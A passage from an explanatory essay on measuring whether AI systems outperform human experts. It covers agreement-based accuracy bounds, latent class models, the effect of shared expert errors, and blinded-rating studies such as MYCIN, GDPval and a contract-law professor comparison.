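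The team then applied the method to published results on three language tasks. The first uses SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are versions of SST, in which people rate how positive or negative a sentence is.

| | SNLI (three answers) | SST (two answers) | SST (five answers) |
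|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 10,000 | 1,821 | 2,210 |
| People labelling each case | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Strict ceiling for the average person | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Approximate ceiling | 0.879 | 0.939 | 0.660 |
| Floor for the best model listed | 0.919 | 0.971 | 0.591 |
| Highest reported confidence score | 0.9999 | 0.62 | No certificate |

On SNLI, the best model's floor of 0.919 is above even the strict ceiling of 0.904. However, its confidence score of 0.9999 is based on the approximate ceiling of 0.879. With that ceiling, the simple rule sets t_u to 0.020 and t_l to about 0.029, which gives a score of 0.9997, and a search raises it to 0.9999. With the strict ceiling, the same formula gives only about 0.7. An earlier model scored 0.93 even though its floor of 0.899 is below the strict ceiling.

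The labels came from crowd workers, so the result could at most show that the model outperformed the average crowd worker, not linguists or other experts. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the result also doesn't indicate what current systems can do.

A few shared mistakes could erase the gap between 0.919 and 0.904. Suppose the majority label is wrong on 5% of the sentence pairs, and the model repeats the mistake on 60% of these and corrects it on 30%. Its true accuracy is then 0.919 − 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.904, which equals the ceiling. The model would probably still be more accurate than the workers, because their true accuracy is probably below the ceiling, but the method could no longer show that it outperforms them.

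### Fifteen experts and a machine that learned their mistakes

The method can also certify a machine that is worse than the experts. Suppose 15 experts answer questions with two possible answers. Each expert is right on 99% of ordinary cases, which make up 85% of the total, and on 40% of misleading cases, which make up the rest. Within each group, the experts make their mistakes independently. The machine always gives the answer that most members of the profession favour, so it is right on every ordinary case and wrong on every misleading one.

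| | Ordinary cases (85%) | Misleading cases (15%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert is right | 99% | 40% | 90.2% |
| Machine is right | 100% | 0% | 85.0% |
| Two experts agree | 98.0% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| Machine agrees with the majority of the 15 | 100% | 78.7% | 96.8% |

(The machine doesn't always match the majority on misleading cases because a panel of 15 sometimes happens to include enough experts who get the case right.)

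With the self-pairs included, the mean pairwise agreement is 91.7%, so the upper bound on the experts' average accuracy is √0.917, or 95.8%. The lower bound on the machine's accuracy is 96.8%. By this method, the machine therefore counts as better than the average expert, although it is about five points worse.

The ceiling is correct, since the experts' true accuracy of 0.902 is below 0.958. The floor fails because it assumes that the machine corrects at least half of the majority's mistakes, and here it corrects almost none. The majority is wrong on 11.8% of all cases, and subtracting these from 96.8% gives the machine's true accuracy of 85%.

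More data makes the error more convincing. Under the simple rule, the confidence score rises from 0.11 with 10,000 cases to 0.995 with 100,000. Adding experts widens the gap between the machine and the experts. With a very large panel, the majority would be wrong on every misleading case, so the estimated lower bound on the machine's accuracy would approach 100%, while the estimated upper bound on the experts' accuracy would settle near 95.5%.

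Training on experts' labels makes this kind of machine likely. If the same profession labels the training data, about 60% of the labels on misleading cases will be wrong. A model trained on these labels would learn the experts' shared mistake but not their occasional slips, as with the faint shadows on X-rays earlier. The machine is one percentage point more accurate than the average expert on ordinary cases and 40 points less accurate on misleading ones, yet it agrees with the majority more often than the average expert does on both.

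Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail on some tasks, for example when labellers collude. The assumptions also fail without collusion if experts have learned the same mistaken rule and a machine has learned it from them.

### Latent class models

The medical statisticians Hui and Walter noted in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. They used a *latent class model*, which treats each patient's true condition as unknown ("latent") and estimates it along with the error rates of everyone who judged the patient.

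For a disease that is either present or absent, the unknowns are the prevalence (the share of patients who have it) and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. The basic model assumes that readers' mistakes are independent of one another among sick patients and also among healthy ones. Each pattern of answers then has a predictable frequency. For two readers,

share that both call positive = prevalence × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

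A computer searches for the values that make the observed pattern of answers most probable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this with any number of answer categories. The procedure:

1. makes a first guess at each patient's condition, for example from the majority vote;
2. estimates each reader's error rates as if those guesses were right;
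3. uses the error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to readers who seem reliable;
4. repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Unlike a plain vote, this method can let one careful reader outweigh two careless ones, but it requires estimating many unknowns. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes a study by Dawid and Skene in which five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Each anaesthetist can mistake any of the four grades for any of the other three, which makes 12 error rates per person and 60 in all, plus three unknowns for how common the grades are.

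### Why two readers are not enough

Suppose two radiologists, A and B, each read 1,000 X-rays for a disease. They both call 410 positive and both call 410 negative. On 90 X-rays only A says positive, and on another 90 only B does. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly, each with half the patients sick and the readers' mistakes independent:

| Explanation | A is right on | B is right on |
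|---|---|---|
| Equally good readers | 90% | 90% |
| A makes no mistakes | 100% | 82% |
| B makes no mistakes | 82% | 100% |

No number of extra X-rays would settle which is true, because there are too many unknowns. Two readers have two sensitivities and two specificities, and the prevalence makes five. The data contain four counts, but once we know the total and three of them, we can work out the fourth. That leaves three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Walter and Irwig give the numbers for other panels:

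| Readers | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

A third reader brings two more unknowns but four more frequencies, just enough to estimate everything. The reason is easiest to see if each reader is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients. Let p be a reader's accuracy and a the agreement between two readers. If their mistakes are independent, 2a − 1 for A and B equals (2p − 1) for A times (2p − 1) for B. Writing out the same equation for the other two pairs and combining all three gives

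(2p_A − 1)² = (2a_AB − 1) × (2a_AC − 1) ÷ (2a_BC − 1)

In the example, A and B agree on 82% of X-rays. If a third reader, C, agrees with each of them on 74%, the formula gives 0.64 × 0.48 ÷ 0.48 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so A is right on 90%. If C instead agrees with A on 80% and with B on 69.2%, the formula gives 1 and A is right on every X-ray. (Taking the positive square root assumes that A is better than a coin toss. If everyone were usually wrong, the agreement rates would be the same.)

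Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if both are given to two groups of patients in which the disease is not equally common. This gives six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six independent frequencies, three from each group. The tests disagree mostly because of false alarms when few people are ill and mostly because of missed cases when most people are ill, so comparing the groups separates the two kinds of error.

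One demonstration of the model used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Laboratory cultures had separately confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients. Among them, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates. The cultures provided no check on false alarms.

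The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups, which is often doubtful. Patients in a specialist hospital, for example, tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The method also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example used two skin tests.

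Researchers have used this design to compare judges with juries. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an analysis by Gastwirth and Sinclair of 411 American trials from the 1950s in which the judge and the jury had each given a verdict. Burglary trials formed one group and car-theft trials the other. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges 1%. It also estimated that judges convicted 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the data provided almost no information about that rate.

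Spencer also points out that "guilty" could mean either that the defendant committed the crime or that the prosecution proved it. The model does not determine which of these the hidden category represents. If both judge and jury respond to the strength of the evidence, the category may well reflect that strength more closely than whether the defendant committed the crime.

### When readers share mistakes

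The estimates can be very inaccurate if the readers' mistakes are not independent. Walter and Irwig fitted the basic model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. According to the model, the second reader missed 36% of cases and the other two missed 24% and 25%. The second reader also raised more than three times as many false alarms.

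Walter and Irwig note that the same results could have arisen because the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes. The second reader would then look worse than they were because they disagreed with the other two. Three readers give only as many frequencies as there are unknowns, so the data can't be used to test this explanation. A machine that was right where two human readers made the same mistake would also look worse than it was.

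The table shows how far off the estimates can be when the three-reader formula is applied to a machine and two equally skilled experts. The examples have known true answers and assume that positive and negative cases are equally common and equally hard.

| What is really happening | Experts agree with each other | Machine agrees with each expert | Estimated accuracy: machine, expert | True accuracy: machine, expert |
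|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 X-rays, reading 1 | 82% | 90% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 90% |
| 100 X-rays, reading 2 | 82% | 90% | 100%, 90% | 81%, 91% |
| Machine is perfect, and each expert repeats 60% of the other's mistakes | 92% | 90% | 94%, 96% | 100%, 90% |
| Machine has learned the profession's mistakes, as in the 15-expert example | 91% | 93% | 98%, 95% | 85%, 90% |

The model gets the first row right because the mistakes there are independent. In every other row, it ranks the worse contestant first. When the two experts are equally skilled, the formula always ranks the machine above them if the machine agrees with them more than they agree with each other, and below them if it agrees less. This is the same ranking that plain agreement scores give, although it looks like an estimate of accuracy.

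Real data show the same tendency to overstate accuracy. Spencer reports on 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose true hearing status was known from a more reliable method. The latent class model used only the three test results.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, true rate | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |
| Missed cases, model's estimate | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
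| False alarms, true rate | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
| False alarms, model's estimate | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |

The model underestimated every error rate, most of them by about half or more. Spencer explains this with a 1988 result by Uebersax. Under widely applicable conditions, the model in effect defines the hidden category to minimize the tests' error rates. If all three tests wrongly flag the same person, the model tends to classify that person as hearing-impaired and count no error.

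A model can sometimes rank tests correctly even when its estimates of their error rates are wrong. In another of Spencer's examples, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. University records showed that the questions missed 26%, 59% and 25% of the graduates who had. The model's estimates were 2%, 45% and 1%. These were far too low, probably because someone who hides or forgets a bad grade does so on every question, but they correctly identified the second question as the worst. This is some reassurance when all the tests share mistakes to a similar degree. It is much less helpful for comparing a machine with experts, because some of those being compared may share the profession's mistakes while others may not.

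### Different assumptions can fit the same data

Researchers can add terms to the model that allow for shared mistakes, but each term adds another unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer. With four or more readers, the data provide more observed frequencies than the basic model has unknowns. Researchers can sometimes use the extra frequencies to detect that the basic model is wrong, but they are much less useful for choosing a replacement.

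Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong pattern of shared mistakes can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. They also found that, with few tests, the usual measures of fit may not distinguish between models that assume different patterns. Two models can therefore fit the recorded answers equally well but give different estimates of who is accurate. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, telling two common forms of dependence apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests.

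Even an unlimited number of experts may not be enough to estimate accuracy. In the 15-expert example, a researcher with a large enough panel would notice that it is almost unanimous on 85% of cases and splits about 60 to 40 on the rest. The basic model would clearly not fit these votes, but the researcher still couldn't tell from them whether the 60% or the 40% were right.

| On the cases that split 60 to 40 | Machine is right on | Average expert is right on |
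|---|---|---|
| The larger group of experts is right | 100% | 93.2% |
| The smaller group is right | 85% | 90.2% |

Both rows predict exactly the same votes, so we cannot use a measure of fit to choose between them. Assuming that the majority is usually right would decide the question in the machine's favour, but that assumption is what is in dispute.

The choice has to come from knowledge of how the readers work. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions partly from a clear definition of the disease and the biology behind the test results. For example, *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, used two laboratory tests that measure the same biological process, so the researchers allowed the tests'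 errors to be related.

The same reasoning applies to a machine trained on experts' labels. Its answers are partly derived from theirs, so even before seeing any data, there is good reason to expect its errors to be related to theirs. A researcher using the basic model would need to explain why the machine did not learn the experts' mistakes. This is easier if the training labels came from outcomes, or from a profession that works with different information.

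### What a small set of verified answers adds

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers, where possible, to check the assumptions. Even a few can be very informative. Suppose a researcher in the 15-expert example obtains laboratory results for 100 cases chosen at random. The majority will be wrong on about 12 of them. If the machine's floor held, the machine should be right on at least half of those 12, but it will be right on almost none. If it had an even chance on each, it would fail on all 12 only about once in 4,000 attempts. The 100 verified cases would therefore show that the certificate was wrong, even though 100,000 unverified cases had seemed to confirm it.

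The check needs more cases when the panel is wrong less often. If the majority errs on only 1% of cases, finding 12 of its mistakes takes about 1,200 verified answers. But at that error rate, the floor can overstate the machine's accuracy by at most one percentage point, because the machine can gain no more than that by repeating the panel's mistakes.

To find out only whether a machine or an expert is more accurate, a researcher can verify fewer answers by choosing cases where the two disagree. When there are two possible answers, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and cases where they agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the 15-expert example, the machine and a randomly chosen expert disagree on 6.85% of cases. The expert is right in about 88% of these disagreements (6% of all cases), and the machine is right in the rest (0.85% of all cases).

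Suppose the researcher verifies 20 randomly chosen disagreements. The expert will be right on at least 15 of them about 97% of the time, compared with about 2% if the expert and the AI were equally accurate. Twenty laboratory results could therefore reverse the conclusion. They would not show how accurate the AI or the expert is overall, because both may be wrong on some of the cases where they agree.

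Verified answers from a random sample of all cases can also improve a latent class model. For the sampled patients, the researcher can count how often the machine and an expert make the same mistake, which can't be determined from the recorded answers alone. The model can then use that count for the remaining patients. But the verified cases have to resemble the others, so the researcher can't rely on results that exist only because a doctor ordered a test, which is the selective labels problem.

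## Have experts rate answers without knowing who gave them

Researchers can check a diagnosis against a laboratory result, but they have no such test for the quality of a treatment plan or a legal memo. Two competent experts will rarely write the same plan, so counting matches between their answers is a poor measure of quality. In blinded rating, other experts judge how good each answer is without knowing who wrote it.

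Rating can also improve on matching when the answers are short, because people often recognise a better answer than the one they would have given. A doctor who has not thought of tuberculosis may see that it explains a patient's week of headaches once a colleague suggests it. The colleague would be marked wrong if the doctor's own answer were the answer key, but may get full credit if the doctor rates the answer instead.

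As long as raters treat answers from machines and people alike, the size of this benefit follows from a simple formula:

visible lead = true lead × (share of right answers that raters accept − share of wrong answers that they accept)

On a yes-or-no task, experts might be right only 60% of the time, while a machine's true accuracy is 65%.

| What the raters do | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | The 5-point lead appears as |
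|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only answers that match their own | 60% | 40% | 1 point |
| Also recognise half of the right answers they would have missed | 80% | 40% | 2 points |
| Also fall for a third of the wrong answers they would have avoided | 80% | 60% | 1 point |

Rating therefore reveals more than matching only if seeing the answers corrects the raters more often than it misleads them.

### Acceptance rates

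Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, proposed a formal version of blinded rating. It involves a lead expert, a second expert and an AI system:

1. The lead expert sets a task, and chance decides whether the second expert or the AI system solves it.
2. The solver replies in an agreed format, which includes a way to report that no solution was found.
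3. The lead expert accepts or rejects the solution under written guidelines, without knowing who solved the task or that a machine is involved at all.
4. After many tasks, the researcher compares two acceptance rates:

p(machine) = machine's accepted solutions ÷ tasks the machine solved

p(expert) = expert's accepted solutions ÷ tasks the expert solved

Saralajew and colleagues interpret a p(machine) far above p(expert) as superhuman ability. The lead expert must be able to check solutions, however slowly, but doesn't have to be able to solve the tasks.

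They also show that ordinary accuracy is a special case. If the lead expert accepts only solutions identical to the second expert's, p(expert) is 100% and no machine can exceed it. A machine can therefore outperform the second expert only if the approval guidelines let the lead expert accept solutions that differ from the second expert's.

The proposal did not include an experiment. With only one expert and one lead expert, the result would mostly reflect those two people. A researcher would do better to collect answers from several experts, and ideally some beginners, and have them all rated by several people who wrote none of the answers. If the raters don't score the experts above the beginners, the ratings probably don't measure expertise. Saralajew and colleagues also suggest slipping in tasks with known solutions to check that the lead expert follows the guidelines.

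Several raters are necessary because one rater's opinion is unreliable. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. By the standard formula, averaging the grades of three professors would raise the reliability to about 0.81, and averaging five would raise it to about 0.87.

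### MYCIN before and after blinding

The developers of MYCIN, the antibiotic program mentioned earlier, first tried to evaluate it with neither blinding nor human competitors. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, describes two such studies of patients with bacteria in the blood. In the first, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, where the program originated, reviewed its advice on 15 cases and approved of just under 75% of it. The second study used ten specialists, half of them from other centres, and again found about 75% approval. (Some of the ten took over a year to return their forms.)

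The team had hoped for at least 90% before any clinical use, so 75% was disappointing. But nobody had measured how often specialists approve of each other's prescriptions, so the team couldn't tell what an expert would score. The raters also knew they were judging a computer, and there was evidence that they held it to a stricter standard. One doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", a fair objection, but one that applies equally to a person who prescribes from a chart.

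The same gap still appears in Pearl's announcement *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026). Pearl, which sells expert-checked AI, reports that the best of 25 models reached 72.7% "expert alignment" on about 510 professional questions. It concludes that the models are below expert level but gives no score for a second expert.

The MYCIN team added both missing elements in their third study, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain. Each case became a written summary of everything known before treatment. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow (a more junior specialist), a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from these summaries. The people could use textbooks and take as long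 as they liked. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. For each case, they first wrote down their own treatment. Next, they saw the ten prescriptions in random order and a common format, and judged whether each was equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. They did not know that a computer had written any of them. In the table, the first two verdicts count as approval.

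| Prescriber | Approving ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by most raters (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
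| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, down from its earlier 75%, but this time it had the best score in the table. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The student came last and the resident near the bottom, which suggests that the ratings at least partly reflected expertise.

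But MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It led the faculty average by 9.5 percentage points, and a rough calculation that treats every rating as independent suggests chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but the low scores of the student and resident may explain much of it. To have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 65% and 55.5%, a study would need about 410 independent ratings for each contestant. This study had 80 ratings for each, covering only ten patients, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as their main limitation.

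*The Problem of Evaluation* later scored the eight raters too. Most of their own treatments were identical to one of the ten prescriptions, so the other seven raters had in effect already judged them. On this measure the raters averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored above every prescriber, including MYCIN. This may overstate their skill, because nothing stopped them from looking at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Still, it's a reason to claim only that MYCIN did well against Stanford's specialists, not against specialists in general.

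### The cases MYCIN lost

MYCIN's treatment failed to win approval from a majority of raters in three cases, and MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone in all three. In one case, four raters had also chosen penicillin, while the other four rejected MYCIN's treatment and wanted a second drug added. In the other two, most raters preferred two drugs together. Penicillin would have been effective against the microbe in all three patients.

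The raters may have been right to favor a second drug, because no one had yet identified the microbe and the first drug could have been a bad guess. But extra drugs also have side effects and encourage resistant infections. The disagreement was about whether the added protection justified those risks, and eight other specialists might have preferred MYCIN's choice.

MYCIN, three faculty specialists and the treatment actually given tied by the outcome reference in the table's last column, since none of them missed a treatable microbe. The three included faculty specialist 5, the specialist whose answers the raters rated lowest, but not the two rated highest, who each missed one.

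The ratings still have some value, because ranking by missed microbes has its own flaws. Five of the seven misses came from a single patient with tuberculous meningitis, so the ranking depends mostly on who thought of tuberculosis in that one case. It also favours anyone who prescribes a lot. The doctors who treated these patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Unlike a count of missed microbes, the raters could take unnecessary drugs into account.

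The raters also often disagreed with one another. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, two raters gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59.1% of the time. They would have agreed about 50% of the time if they had approved prescriptions at random at the overall rate of 53.5%. Such noisy ratings pull everyone's score towards the middle, which makes a real difference between two specialists hard to see. In 37 of the 800 ratings, raters contradicted themselves by rejecting a treatment identical to their own or judging the same treatment differently for two prescribers. Some had probably let the dose influence them, although their instructions were to judge the choice of drug.

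### Professional work in 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blinded rating on a far larger scale. It collected 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet, from professionals in 44 occupations who had 14 years of experience on average. A task took them about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and models. Each model did each task three times, and three raters judged each attempt.

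The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Later models have scored much higher. Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4* gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4. In April 2026, Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These percentages include ties, so 50% is not the point at which a model equals a professional. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is exactly as good as its opponent, but scores 60%. A claim of superiority needs more wins than losses, and the combined score can't always show that:

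| Wins | Ties | Losses | Reported score | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13% | 17% | 83% | The model |
| 10% | 73% | 17% | 83% | The professional |

The pattern in the second row is unlikely, but a reader who has only the 83% figure can't rule it out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard reports wins separately.

It also matters who did the rating. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts, but each comparison took an expert over an hour on average, so the team also trained a model to do it. The model agreed with human raters 66% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 71% of the time. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, put the newest models at or above human level in about 80% of cases. ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026) quotes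 him as saying that the evaluator may be a person or a program. An automatic rater predicts what experts would prefer, so its verdicts aren't independent evidence that experts approve.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert thought the model's work was better. The team was studying how serious the model's failures were, and did not change the model's score. Changing it would have been discrepant analysis, because only the losses were rechecked. Suppose a model wins 50 comparisons and loses 50, and second raters reverse 23% of the wins and 23% of the losses. Rechecking only the losses would raise the model's wins to 61.5, while rechecking all 100 comparisons would leave them at 50, because equal numbers of wins and losses would be reversed.

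OpenAI's newest figures compare two models, so they are less informative about how AI compares with people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal version with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI needed done, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

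One likely reason for such a contrast is that GDPval tasks come with complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. A blinded comparison measures performance on the task as the researcher sets it, but much of a professional's skill may lie in finding out what the task is.

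### Law professors and three-minute answers

In law, experts may accept two opposite conclusions if both are well argued, so rating is a natural choice. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors of contract law who taught from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about what a court had held, and others were about an invented dispute or whether a rule was good policy. Each professor answered ten questions that a colleague had written. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook.

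The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. AI answers won 75.33% of the comparisons with professors' answers. All 16 professors chose the AI answer more often than not, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. The professors flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

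The professors' results varied widely. One won only 2.96% of contests against the two systems, while the best won 51.15%. The difference between the best professor and Gemini was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these systems beat the average professor in the group, but not that they beat the best one.

The professors were also at a disadvantage because they were asked to spend no more than about three minutes writing, without research, as they might when a student stops them after class. That comparison is realistic, and a student can learn from it which quick answer is likely to be better. But it doesn't establish the strongest of the claims distinguished earlier, that the AI's answer is better than what a professor would write with an hour and a library.

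To keep the lengths comparable, Salinas and colleagues asked the systems for 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 for a difficult point. They took this range from model answers that the professors had supplied with their own questions, not from the three-minute answers that the systems' answers were compared with. Longer answers tended to win, so the systems may have had some advantage if the three-minute answers were shorter.

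To see how much style mattered, the researchers measured seven features, including length, readability and confidence of tone, and calculated how often the AI answers should have won based on these alone. The AI answers won more often than that, so some of their advantage probably came from the content, although a fluent answer may have appealing qualities that none of the seven features capture.

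The judges also agreed with one another more than a general preference for the AI answers would explain. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard. It probably is, but that standard could include mistakes the judges share. For the policy questions, there may be no standard beyond good argument. For questions about what a court held, someone could have checked each answer against the case to see whether the judges preferred the accurate ones.

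Salinas and colleagues then used another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge nine more systems, after finding that it predicted the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every system ranked above the professors. The order of the systems is less certain than these results suggest, because automatic judges can go badly wrong on legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked three models' written answers in a Polish legal examination and awarded 85 to 90 points, far more than the human examiners did, even though it had been given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Checking a judge against experts on a few cases gives little protection. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a judge built on Gemini agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons (72%), but with so small a sample, the true rate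 could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

### Asking experts to improve the machine's answer

A more demanding design gives experts the machine's answer and asks them to improve it. Other raters then compare the original with the edited version, without knowing which is which. If the raters clearly prefer the edited versions, the experts knew something that the machine had left out. If they don't, the machine may have reached or passed the limit of expert knowledge, but this result alone doesn't prove it.

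If experts fail to improve an AI system's answer by editing it, this shows that they added little that the raters valued in the time they had. The answer may still be wrong. An editor who believes the same error will leave it in, and raters who believe it may mark down a correction. A fluent draft can also steer an expert away from a better answer that the expert would have reached without it. A researcher can test for this by having other experts answer the same question without seeing the draft.

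If a study makes too few comparisons, it may also look as if experts could not improve the answers when they did. Suppose editing improves one answer in five and makes no difference to the rest. Raters must pick one version of each answer. They pick the better version 75% of the time when there is a difference, and choose at random when there is none. The edited versions would then win 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55% of comparisons. A study with 100 comparisons would have less than a one in five chance of detecting an advantage this small. It would need about 780 comparisons to have a four in five chance.

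### What raters reward besides being right

The formula at the start of this section assumes that raters accept a machine's wrong answers as often as a person's. They may accept the machine's more often, because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. For example, a machine and an expert might each be right on 80% of cases. If raters accept every right answer, 30% of the expert's wrong answers and 60% of the machine's, the expert's acceptance rate is 86% and the machine's is 92%, although they are right equally often. To check for this, a researcher can plant answers with known errors, some in the machine's style and some in the expert's, and count how many of each the raters catch.

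Appearance may well have influenced the GDPval results. Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 48% on slide presentations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). This suggests that layout and visual design swayed the raters, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that text tasks also come from different occupations, so format may not be the whole explanation. In another experiment, GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when they told it to check its files for errors and fix their formatting, and let it choose the best of several attempts. Some of that gain may reflect more accurate work, but the most visible change was that stray black squares disappeared from its PDFs.

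Appearance matters to clients, so it should count when the question is whose work a client would prefer. If the question is who has better judgement, one way to keep appearance from affecting the ratings is to have the same editor rewrite every answer, human and machine, in the same plain prose. The editor has to take care not to correct or introduce any mistakes.

Raters may also recognise who wrote an answer by its style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content. They acknowledge that raters may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and that Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five raters each read up to 100 university application essays, half of them AI-written, and judged how likely each was to be written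 by AI. Most raters could tell the two kinds apart, though imperfectly. Researchers should therefore ask raters to guess the source of each answer after they finish rating, and report whether the AI system still wins among raters who guessed wrong or had no idea.

Raters also favour answers that agree with their own. In MYCIN's third study, writing down a treatment first made the specialists think about the patient, but it also gave them a position to defend. To test for this effect, a study could have half of the raters write their own answers before reading the contestants' answers, and the other half read first. If the two halves rank the contestants differently, the ranking depends partly on the raters' commitment to their own answers.

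None of these precautions helps with a correct answer that the profession rejects. In one of the ten meningitis cases, MYCIN prescribed drugs for tuberculosis, and two of the eight raters judged this unacceptable. If the patient was the one with tuberculous meningitis, as seems likely, those two rejected an effective treatment that five of the other prescribers had missed. The other six raters outvoted them, but if all eight had rejected the treatment, MYCIN would have lost the case despite being right.

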